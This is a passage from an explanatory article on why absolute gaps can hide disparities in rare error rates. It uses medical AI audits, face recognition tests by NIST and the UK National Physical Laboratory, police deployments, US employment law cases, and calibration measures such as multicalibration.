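| Undiagnosed patients | 10 | 60 |
| Undiagnosed patients flagged | 2 | 12 |
| Measured sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 83% | 48% |

The auditor measures a gap of zero when the true gap is 35 points. A larger sample with the same kind of labels would only make the auditor more confident in this incorrect estimate.

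If $d$ is the share of a group's patients with a diagnosis, and $s_d$ and $s_u$ are the model's sensitivities for diagnosed and undiagnosed patients, then

$$\text{measured sensitivity} - \text{true sensitivity} = (1-d)(s_d - s_u).$$

The error is zero if doctors have diagnosed everyone with the disease, or if the model finds undiagnosed patients as easily as diagnosed ones. The second condition is optimistic for a model trained on the same records, because it was trained to treat undiagnosed patients as healthy. In the example, the error is 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 points for group A and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 points for group B.

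The labels also count some of the model's correct detections as errors. Suppose the model flags 100 truly healthy people in each group. An auditor would count 102 false positives in group A and 112 in group B, because the undiagnosed patients the model flagged are labeled healthy. The measured false positive rates are about 0.10% and 0.11%, a negligible gap. Measured positive predictive value is 44% in group A and 24% in group B, although the true figures are 45% and 32%. A developer who raised group B's threshold to improve its predictive value could make the model miss the patients whom doctors had overlooked.

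Measured sensitivity can even be higher in the group where true sensitivity is lower. If doctors recognise only the most obvious cases in group B, the model may flag 38 of those 40 patients. Measured sensitivity is then 95% in group B and 90% in group A, while true sensitivity is 50% in group B and 83% in group A.

Real labels have this weakness to varying degrees. In the chest X-ray data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, a finding that nobody mentioned counts as absent, so when a radiologist overlooks a finding, the X-ray is labeled healthy for it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their labels, which come from clinical records, may already contain the bias they were looking for. They also warn that the software that extracts labels from written reports might work worse for some groups.

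For suicide, the problem is how officials classify deaths. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 American deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials recorded as suicide or as injury of undetermined intent. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds that a death was recorded as undetermined rather than as suicide were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for White people, and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people as for White people. Not every undetermined death is a suicide, so these ratios don't measure the number of errors. But they support the suggestion from Coley's team that misrecorded suicides may have affected their results for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. If a model flagged a visit before a misclassified suicide, the audit would have counted the flag as a false alarm.

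Checking the labels directly requires examining many people when the disease is rare. In the example, 48 people in group B have the disease but were neither diagnosed nor flagged. A researcher who examined undiagnosed, unflagged people at random would find about one such case per 2,080 people. If the disease affected 10% of the group and everything else stayed in proportion, the figure would be one in 20.

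## What have face recognition and drug testing shown?

Face recognition testers usually know who is in each photograph, so they rarely have to deal with missing labels. They can pair photographs of different people to create as many pairs that should not match as they need. This lets them measure false positive rates of one in 100,000 for each group separately.

### False matches and false non-matches

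A face recognition algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the algorithm declares a match. The false match rate, a kind of false positive rate, is the share of comparisons between two different people that the algorithm wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate, a kind of false negative rate, is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it fails to match. As Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, operators almost always choose a threshold that makes false matches much rarer than false non-matches.

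One reason is that a search compares one face with many others. Suppose police compare a stranger's photograph with 1,000 mugshots. If each comparison has a 0.001% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match in the search is about 1%. If each has a 0.05% chance, the chance for the search is about 39%. A gap of 0.049 percentage points per comparison becomes a gap of about 38 points per search.

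The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition algorithms for two decades. Its 2019 study of demographic differences found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Algorithms varied a lot, and in searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

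Howard and colleagues copied out the 2019 results for 126 algorithms, which NIST had tested on mugshots of eight groups defined by race and sex. These are the figures for one of them:

| | Lowest group | Highest group | Absolute gap | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.049 points | 50 |
| False non-match rate | 1.29% | 6.54% | 5.25 points | 5.1 |

The disparity in false non-matches is about a hundred times as large as the disparity in false matches when measured by subtraction, but only a tenth as large when measured by division. This algorithm is not unusual. Across the 126 algorithms, the ratio was typically 40 to 50 for false matches and 4 to 9 for false non-matches.

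The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, pointed to false match rates below 1% in the NIST data "despite the magnitude of differences identified". But low rates limit only the absolute gaps between groups, not the ratios. A 1% false match rate would also be useless for police work, because a search of 1,000 mugshots would almost certainly return an innocent person.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes a running table of false match rates, last updated in March 2025. Testers set each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.003%, then measure the rate in 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. The table gives the highest and lowest rates, their ratio, and several measures of spread, but not the highest rate minus the lowest.

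Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports a July 2022 result for the company Corsight AI. The worst group's false non-match rate was 1.01 times the geometric mean of all groups' rates, but the worst group's false match rate was 20.63 times the mean. A few very high rates affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. If the mean false match rate was about 0.003%, the worst group's was still only about 0.06%. At the time, Corsight was announcing equal false match rates for its Black and white test groups. Both results can be true because NIST's figure also covers other regions and ages.

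### How the field argued over the measure

In 2020, scientists at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) as a single score for face recognition. Let $A$ be the largest absolute gap in false match rate between any two groups, and $B$ the largest absolute gap in false non-match rate. Then

$$\text{FDR} = 1 - \left[\alpha A + (1-\alpha) B\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the user cares about false matches. A score of 1 means that all groups have the same error rates. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the score is one minus the average odds difference from the software packages described earlier.

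NIST scientists responded in 2021 with the Inequity Rate (IR), which replaces both gaps with ratios:

$$\text{IR} = \left(\frac{\text{highest FMR}}{\text{lowest FMR}}\right)^{\alpha} \times \left(\frac{\text{highest FNMR}}{\text{lowest FNMR}}\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here FMR is the false match rate and FNMR the false non-match rate, and perfect equality gives a score of 1.

When Howard and colleagues applied both measures to the 126 algorithms with $\alpha$ at 0.5, more than 95% of the FDR scores fell between 0.9 and 1. The false match rates were so small that the score was in practice one minus half the gap in false non-match rates. For the typical algorithm, the false match gap contributed as much as the false non-match gap only when $\alpha$ exceeded 0.99. A buyer who set $\alpha$ at 0.9 to give false matches more weight would therefore still have chosen an algorithm almost entirely by its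 false non-matches, and nobody had documented this.

The Inequity Rate, whose scores ranged from 2.4 to about 26, did not have this problem. But like any ratio, it has no upper limit, and it is undefined if a group has no errors of one kind.

Howard and colleagues proposed a third measure, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It borrows the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For error rates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in $n$ groups with average $\bar{x}$,

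$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \times \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}, \qquad \text{GARBE} = \alpha\, G_{\text{FMR}} + (1-\alpha)\, G_{\text{FNMR}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if a single group has all the errors. It measures relative disparity because the formula divides by the average rate. With two groups, it reduces to $(R-1)/(R+1)$, where $R$ is the rate ratio. Žliobaitė's normalised difference takes the same form when the outcome is rare and the groups are of equal size.

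The next table applies the three measures to the algorithm above, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The second column repeats the calculation as if every group had the same false match rate. The GARBE calculation assumes just two groups, one with both lowest rates and one with both highest.

| Measure | Actual false match rates | Equal false match rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 0.97350 | 0.97375 |
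| Inequity Rate | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| GARBE | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Removing a fiftyfold disparity changes the first score by 0.00025 and cuts the other two by more than half.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate is defensible with a properly chosen weight. A search involves many comparisons with strangers and at most a few with the right person, so a one-point rise in the false match rate produces far more errors than a one-point rise in the false non-match rate. A weight above 0.99 on the false match rate is then reasonable, and the differences can still be translated into numbers of people. But users would have to know to raise the weight, because the default is 0.5.

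GARBE has weaknesses too. Howard and colleagues show that merging groups can hide a disparity. Error counts of 5, 5 and 10 give a coefficient of 0.25, but combining the first two groups gives 10 and 10, and a coefficient of 0. They value the measure partly because it works when a group has no errors, but it fails when no group has any, because it divides by the average rate, which is then zero. Like other relative measures, it also doesn't reflect how high the error rates are overall. They therefore plot it against overall accuracy and discard any algorithm that another beats on both, leaving nine of the 126 candidates.

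Papers often report several of these scores together, as *Fairness Under Cover* (2024) does in a study of partly covered faces. The international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), covers how testers should assign people to groups and how they should estimate and report differences in performance. It does not set a limit on how large a difference is acceptable.

### The UK police database

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photos taken in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the Cognitec algorithm that police use for these searches.

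The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers to search about 180,000 custody images, divided equally by sex and between Asian, Black and White people. In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any result above the threshold was a false positive. In another 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database. The false positive rates below are shares of searches, not of individual comparisons.

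| Threshold | False positive rate, White | Asian | Black | Black–White gap, points | Black–White ratio | Widest sensitivity gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 39.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 21.3 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 5.5 | about 140 | 0.7 |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6 | no finite value | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | undefined | 11.0 |

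As in the bell-curve example, raising the threshold closes the false positive gap but increases the ratio and opens a sensitivity gap. At 0.90, the algorithm finds 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White ones and 87% of Black ones.

The ratio of 140 is very uncertain because the White rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 points, exactly as it would if all the false positives came from a single volunteer. The Black and Asian rates are much more certain, and their difference from the White rate is highly significant ($p < 0.001$). The largest contrast appears when the rates are split by both race and sex, with 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women.

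A false positive here affects the person in the database, who may become a suspect, not the stranger in the submitted photograph. The two usually belong to the same group, so the number of people affected in each group also depends on whose photographs police submit. At a threshold of 0.70, if police submitted equal numbers of photographs from all six groups, 37% of the top false candidates would be Black women and 4% would be White men. If the photographs matched the profile of people arrested in England and Wales, 9% would be Black women and 29% would be White men.

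The laboratory calls a system equitable if performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it is inconsequential for the people concerned. The second condition is easier to meet when the test is small. At a threshold of 0.85, the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the laboratory judged the differences too small to test for significance with its sample. With ten times as many volunteers, it might have reached a different conclusion about the same algorithm.

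According to the Home Office, the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that neither the Home Office nor the police would say which threshold they use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting the algorithm finds over 99% of people in the database. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm did so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap between Black and White people was between 5 and 39 points. The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the test one, which gives every search more chances of a false match.

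Wilding and Boffey also report that, after learning of the bias in September 2024, police chiefs ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. The documents don't show how many of the lost matches were correct.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the company Idemia. In its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory found a range of thresholds at which the new algorithm made no errors in any group. Differences appeared only outside that range, such as at a much higher threshold where the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian volunteers and 92.5% of Black ones. A zero gap is much better evidence of fairness when sensitivity is perfect than when it is poor. Still, the volunteers'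 photographs were mostly clear and well posed. Police inspectors found that officers submit images that are blurred or contain several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### Ten false alerts in three million faces

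Live face recognition compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports that cameras in London scanned more than three million faces from September 2024 to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. The deployments led to 962 arrests. Officers did not stop four of the ten misidentified people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

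Eight of the ten were Black. In its report, the force called this "a very small sample size" and said the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called it disturbing that 80% of the innocent people flagged were Black.

Comparing error rates requires the number of Black people who walked past the cameras, which neither figure takes into account. If half of the three million faces belonged to Black people, their false alert rate was four times everyone else's. If 30% did, it was about nine times. The absolute gap is below 0.001 percentage points in both cases.

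Whether the imbalance is significant also depends on the missing number. If the alerts were independent, eight out of ten would be significant at the usual 5% level only if less than 44% of the faces scanned belonged to Black people. About 13.5% of Londoners were Black in the 2021 census, but police choose where to place the cameras, so the share among passers-by could be much higher. Readers can't check the force's statement without knowing that share.

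The force has since reported 12 false alerts in a year from a similar number of faces (*Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). It also says that the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant bias in its system, but others dispute this reading (Biometric Update, *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*). Smaller trials can show even less about bias. Police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*), which would put all the errors in one group whether or not the algorithm was biased.

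The small gap is informative about the total harm, since ten brief mistakes in a year, eight of them affecting Black people, are few for a city of nine million. The gap is less informative about how each group would be affected if the force scanned more faces, lengthened its list of wanted people or lowered the threshold. Essex Police paused its live face recognition system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

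### The four-fifths rule

The same problem arose in American employment law with tests that almost everyone passes, where failing is the rare event. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a practice that puts one racial group at a disadvantage, known as disparate impact, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

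The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, include a rule of thumb for spotting such practices. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below four fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the result is 0.67.

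The four-fifths rule compares success rates, so it can't detect a disparity in rare failures. If at least 80% of every group passes, no ratio can fall below 0.8. If 0.3% of white employees failed a test, the rule would not be triggered until more than 20% of Black employees failed, 67 times the white rate. The Guidelines did allow smaller differences to count if they were "significant in both statistical and practical terms".

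### Jones v. City of Boston

The Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year and could fire those who tested positive. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them officers who had lost their jobs after positive tests for cocaine, sued together with an association of minority officers. They argued that the test was unreliable for Black people's hair. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for New England, decided their first appeal in 2014. The data covered the eight years from 1999 to 2006:

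| | Black officers and cadets | White officers and cadets | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested positive for cocaine | 1.3% | just under 0.3% | more than 4 |
| Did not test positive | 98.7% | just over 99.7% | 0.99 |

The absolute gap is 1 percentage point in both rows, but the ratio depends on which outcome one counts, as it does with sensitivities and miss rates. The department easily satisfied the four-fifths rule when judged by pass rates, even though Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail the test, which put their careers at risk.

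These are rates of positive tests, not false positive rates. Nobody knew how many of the officers had used cocaine, so the figures alone can't show that the test made more mistakes for Black officers. At the first stage of a disparate impact case, though, plaintiffs only have to show that the practice affects the groups differently.

The department argued that the difference was too small to matter in practice, but the court disagreed. The difference was extremely unlikely to be due to chance, given thousands of tests over eight years, and the court held that this was enough to establish a disparate impact. It refused to add a requirement of practical significance, partly because nobody had offered a definition precise enough for employers and judges to apply. It also held that the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, could not outweigh strong statistical evidence.

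The court saw other protections against lawsuits over trivial differences. In a small workforce, a trivial difference will rarely be statistically significant, and an employer can still justify the practice. But the first protection weakens as the data grow. With a million tests per group, the difference between failure rates of 1.00% and 1.05% would be statistically significant, though few people would call it a serious disparity. Statistical significance shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but doesn't measure how large it is. In Boston, the difference was statistically significant and, measured by failure rates, also large.

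The ruling did not settle whether the department had broken the law. In a second appeal in 2016, the First Circuit accepted that the hair test was related to the job, but sent the case back for a decision on whether the department had refused a less discriminatory alternative. The plaintiffs had suggested following up positive hair tests with a series of urine tests. When the outcome is rare, this remedy requires little extra testing, since only the few people who fail need follow-up tests. The city settled in 2023 for $2.6 million.

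### What courts and agencies made of it

American courts have not agreed on practical significance. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit ruled that a statistically significant difference in pass rates on a written exam was too small to support a claim, noting that the difference would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed. That reasoning suits a result that depends on two people better than one based on thousands of tests.

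Federal agencies have changed position more than once. In 2020, the Labor Department office that oversees government contractors adopted a rule that generally required its investigators to find practical as well as statistical significance before accusing a contractor of discrimination. The office withdrew those requirements in 2023. That same year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidance on hiring software warning employers that passing the four-fifths rule does not prove that a tool is lawful. The commission removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, and in April President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not change Title VII, which also allows employees to bring such claims in court.

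## What should be reported beside the gap?

An auditor who has the counts behind a gap can recover most of the information lost by subtracting. In the audit below, a model screens two groups for a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%. Group B is a fifth the size of group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| True cases | 200 | 40 |
| Cases found | 180 | 30 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 10 |
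| False alarms | 400 | 240 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 11% |

These rows should come first in any report, because a reader can calculate every other measure from them. They require a correct label for each person. A rate based on a handful of cases looks as reliable as one based on thousands, so comparisons between the groups need intervals.

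| Comparison of B with A | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity gap | 15 points | 1 to 29 points |
| Ratio of false negative rates | 2.5 | 1.3 to 4.9 |
| False positive gap | 0.4 points | 0.32 to 0.48 points |
| Ratio of false positive rates | 3 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| Gap in predictive value | 20 points | 15 to 25 points |

The interval for a rate ratio $R$ comes from its logarithm. If the groups have $a$ and $b$ errors among $n_a$ and $n_b$ people who could have had one, the limits are

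$$\ln R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n_a} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{n_b}},$$

converted back from logarithms. For a rare error, $1/a$ and $1/b$ dominate, so precision depends on the number of errors and hardly at all on how many healthy people the auditor tested. The formula fails when either group has no errors.

### What each line supports

The sensitivity gap is probably real, but it could be very small or very large. Even the evidence that it exists depends on very few people. With the simple formula used here, one more detected case in group B would have pushed the lower limit just below zero. A formula better suited to small samples gives a range of 3 to 31 points. The auditor may conclude that the model seems to miss more cases in group B, but 40 cases are too few to say how many more.

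The false negative rate is easier to picture as missed cases per 100 true cases, which is 10 in group A and 25 in group B. Stating it this way doesn't change its uncertainty, and it still covers only diagnosed cases.

The evidence for a gap in false positives is much stronger than the evidence for a gap in sensitivity. Healthy people in group B get false alarms about three times as often, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. This gap would still pass a limit of 1 percentage point, and the equalized odds difference, 0.15, reflects only the sensitivity gap.

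For each detected case there are 2.2 false alarms in group A and 8 in group B, a ratio of 3.6. Because the prevalences are equal, the ratio comes entirely from the error rates, with a factor of 3 from false positives and 1.2 from sensitivity. A doctor may conclude that a flag in group B deserves less confidence. But the number of false alarms per detected case is undefined if the model finds no cases, and it doesn't carry over to a clinic with a different prevalence. It is also wrong if the auditor deliberately put extra ill people in the test set, and the auditor then has to recalculate it from the error rates and the real prevalence.

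Expected errors per 100,000 people show how much work and harm the error rates would cause. Group A would have 10 missed cases and 200 false alarms, and group B would have 25 and 600. If group B had group A's error rates, the model would find six more of the group's 40 cases and raise 160 fewer false alarms. The two kinds of error need separate columns because false alarms are so much more common that a single total would hide differences in missed cases. When prevalence differs, the group with more disease will have more missed cases per 100,000 even at equal sensitivity, so this measure can't replace missed cases per 100 true cases.

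### The threshold rule

All these figures are calculated at one threshold. A report should give the threshold's value, who chose it and why, and whether it is the same for both groups.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should depend on the harms of a false alarm and a missed case. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. In general, using a threshold of $t$ means accepting up to $(1-t)/t$ false alarms per true case.

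Readers who know the threshold can also use predictive value to check the model. If the predicted risks are right within a group, everyone flagged has a risk of at least $t$, so the predictive value must be at least $t$. Group B's predictive value is 11%, with an interval of about 7% to 15%. If the threshold was a predicted risk of 20%, the model must be overestimating risk for the people it flags in group B, but if it was 5%, the predictive value is consistent with accurate predicted risks.

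The same reasoning leads to net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from detected cases after weighting them by the harm that the threshold implies:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{N} - \frac{\text{FP}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the group. The table gives the result per 100,000 people if the audit's counts came from each of three thresholds.

| Threshold | False alarms accepted per case | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B |
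|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 79 | 43 |
| 10% | 9 | 68 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 40 | −75 |

At a 10% threshold, the model's net benefit for group A is equivalent to finding 68 cases per 100,000 people with no false alarms, compared with only eight for group B. At a 20% threshold, group B would be better off if the model flagged nobody. A group's net benefit is negative when the threshold is higher than the model's positive predictive value for that group.

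Monnerat writes in *63 Ways to Measure Clinical AI Fairness* that, of the 63 fairness metrics Matos and colleagues collected, only subgroup net benefit measures whether decisions help or harm patients. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, treat it as a way to connect a model's fairness with health equity.

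Subtracting one group's net benefit from the other's can also hide a disparity. Net benefit cannot exceed prevalence, so at a threshold of 10% the two groups score 0.00068 and 0.00008, a difference of 0.0006. Dividing by prevalence gives 0.68 and 0.08. Van Calster and colleagues call this standardised net benefit, and note that decision scientists object to it because how common a disease is affects how useful a model can be. That objection is weak when the two groups have the same prevalence.

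### Setting a relative tolerance

A tolerance can grow and shrink with the rate it applies to. One way is to allow a gap up to a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the lower rate, with a floor $\delta$ for differences too small to matter to anyone:

$$\left|\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B\right| \le \max\left(\rho \times \text{lower rate},\ \delta\right).$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.25 and the floor $\delta$ is 0.0001, or ten false alarms per 100,000 healthy people. The audit's lower rate is 0.2%, so the rule allows a gap of 0.05 percentage points, and the actual gap is eight times that. Rates of 1 and 5 in a million would pass because their difference is below the floor. Without the floor, the rule would reject a model over a difference of four false alarms per million healthy people. A floor of 0.01, a common default in software, would let nearly any model for a rare disease pass.

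The choice of $\rho$ is a judgment about how unequal two people's chances of an error may be, and the choice of $\delta$ depends on the harm of each error and the number of people the model will screen. The mathematics doesn't determine either value, so someone should choose both before seeing the results.

The fraction should apply to misses, not to sensitivity. If group A's false negative rate is 10%, the rule would let group B's rise to 12.5%. If the rule applied to sensitivity instead, group B's sensitivity could fall to 72%, 18 points below group A's, and the model could miss 28% of group B's cases.

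*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* compares groups by ratio, with limits set 10% and 20% on either side of 1. The ratios for how well patients were ranked were close to 1, but the ratios for calibration error, the distance between predicted and observed risks, often fell outside the 20% limits. A correction that improved overall calibration made those ratios worse, so a report needs to give each group's error next to the ratio.

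### Showing that two rates are close enough

Many audits test whether the difference between groups is statistically significant. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung cancer, reshuffled its data 1,000 times to test for differences in sensitivity and false positive rate between sexes, races and hospitals. Such a test can detect a difference but can't show that there is none. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about calibration tests, where researchers sometimes mistake a nonsignificant result from a small sample for proof of a good model.

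An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the auditor may declare the rates equivalent only if the data rule that out. In the usual version, the whole 90% interval for the gap must lie inside the tolerance. (It is 90% because the auditor runs two one-sided tests, one at each end, with a 5% risk of error in each.)

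Suppose the model had found 35 of group B's 40 cases, a sensitivity of 87.5%. The gap would be 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −9 to 14 and a 90% interval from −7 to 12. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points doesn't establish equivalence either, so the audit is inconclusive.

With 30 times as many people and the same rates, the 95% interval would run from 0.5 to 4.5 points and the 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.2. The sensitivities would then be significantly different, because the 95% interval excludes zero, and also equivalent within 5 points, because the 90% interval lies within that margin.

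An equivalence test is useful only if its tolerance is well chosen, though. In the original audit, the 90% interval for the false positive gap runs from 0.33 to 0.47 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the auditor would conclude with high confidence that the false positive rates are equivalent, even though one is about three times the other. If the tolerance is instead a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, the 90% interval for the ratio, 2.6 to 3.4, lies entirely outside it, and the auditor can conclude that the disparity exceeds the limit.

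### When the model reports a risk

Many medical models give doctors a predicted risk instead of a flag. An absolute difference can make their errors look small too. If a model predicts a risk of 0.1% for a group whose true risk is 0.4%, the absolute calibration error is 0.003, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Yet the disease is four times as common as the model predicts. Among 40,000 such people, a hospital would plan for 40 cases and see 160.

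The simplest addition is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of cases divided by the sum of the predicted risks. Here it is 4, with a 95% interval of about 3.4 to 4.7. For the ADNEX model, Van Calster and colleagues found a ratio of 1.23 in new patients, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than predicted.

The ratio is imprecise when a group has few cases. Its relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases, so the margin is about 31% either way with 40 cases, and reducing it to 20% requires about 96. That is just below the 100 to 200 cases that early guidance recommended for validating a model.

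*Peeking into a black box*, a study that compared predicted and observed risks by demographic group, warns that a ratio of 1 can still hide large errors in opposite directions. If a model predicts 0.05% for half a group and 0.15% for the other half, but the true risks are 0.15% and 0.05% respectively, the ratio for the whole group is exactly 1.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, address this by requiring calibration within many overlapping subgroups and at each level of predicted risk. Let $v$ be a predicted risk and $q$ the true share of people with the event among members of a subgroup who receive that prediction. A model is multicalibrated if, apart from very small sets of people,

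$$|v - q| \le \alpha$$

for every subgroup in a chosen collection and every $v$. The subgroups can be combinations of any recorded attributes, such as older women with a certain test result. This stops a model from giving everyone in a group the group's average risk when the data could separate the ill from the healthy.

They prefer this to equal error rates and use a weather forecast to explain why. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are as good as anyone could expect, but the days that stayed dry had been given an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second. In their view, different false positive rates aren't necessarily a sign of discrimination when outcomes are uncertain.

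But the tolerance $\alpha$ is absolute. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) set it at 0.01 for models that predict which emergency patients two Boston hospitals will admit. Correcting for combinations of race, ethnicity and gender reduced the average calibration error among those subgroups from 0.083 to 0.065 at one hospital and from 0.111 to 0.080 at the other. An error of 0.01 is small compared with the hospitals' admission rates of 29.5% and 16.3% of visits, but it is ten times the prevalence of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A model that predicted zero risk for everyone would pass in every subgroup with a true risk below 1%.

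### The proportional version

La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, point out that a multicalibrated model can have larger percentage errors in groups where the event is less common. Doctors might then learn to distrust its predictions for those groups. They limit the error as a share of the true rate instead:

$$\frac{|v - q|}{q} \le \alpha.$$

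In the example, this is 0.003/0.004, or 75%, which exceeds any reasonable limit. The rule also limits the ratio between the true risks of two groups that receive the same prediction. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that ratio is at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 sets no limit on the ratio when the prediction is 0.5%, because the true risks can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5%.

La Cava and colleagues tested an algorithm that adjusts a finished model to meet this condition, first in simulations and then on emergency admissions. It controlled several measures of fair calibration at once, with almost no loss in classification performance. Those results are encouraging, but because admission is a common outcome, they are weak evidence of how well the algorithm would work with 40 cases.

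The measure also treats underestimates and overestimates differently. Predicting zero for a group at real risk counts as an error of only 100%, while predicting 0.4% when the true rate is 0.1% counts as 300%. The measure is undefined where no cases occur, so the method needs a minimum for the divisor. When the true rate is below that minimum, the measure becomes an absolute tolerance again.

### Scaling by noise and by class

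*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) combines the subgroups into one number. For each subgroup, the method sorts people by predicted risk and finds the range of predictions over which total outcomes differ most from total predicted risk. The subgroup's error is that difference divided by its size. If everyone in a group of 40,000 has a predicted risk of 0.1%, 40 people are expected to fall ill. If 160 do, the error is 120/40,000, the same 0.003 as before.

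Next they divide the error by the noise that chance would produce in a perfectly calibrated model. In this group, the error is about 19 times the noise, so it is easy to detect. In a group of 400 people with the same risks, it would be only about 1.9 times the noise, which is close to what chance alone produces.

Adjusting for noise matters when there are many small subgroups. Guy and colleagues predicted which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer. Recalibrating the model cut its overall error from 0.057 to 0.004. Without the noise adjustment, the worst subgroup's error seemed to rise from 0.41 to 0.53, because the measure mostly reflected noise in tiny groups. With the adjustment, the worst subgroup's error fell from 0.057 to 0.017.

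As they acknowledge, the adjustment understates the errors of small groups when the model is far from calibrated. Their final score also multiplies the result by the noise for the whole population, which restores a scale from 0 to 1. If the group of 40,000 belonged to a population of a million with similar predictions, its error of 0.003 would enter the score as 0.0006. For a rare label, an auditor should report the error divided by its noise, to show whether the error is real, and the observed-to-expected ratio, to show how large it is.

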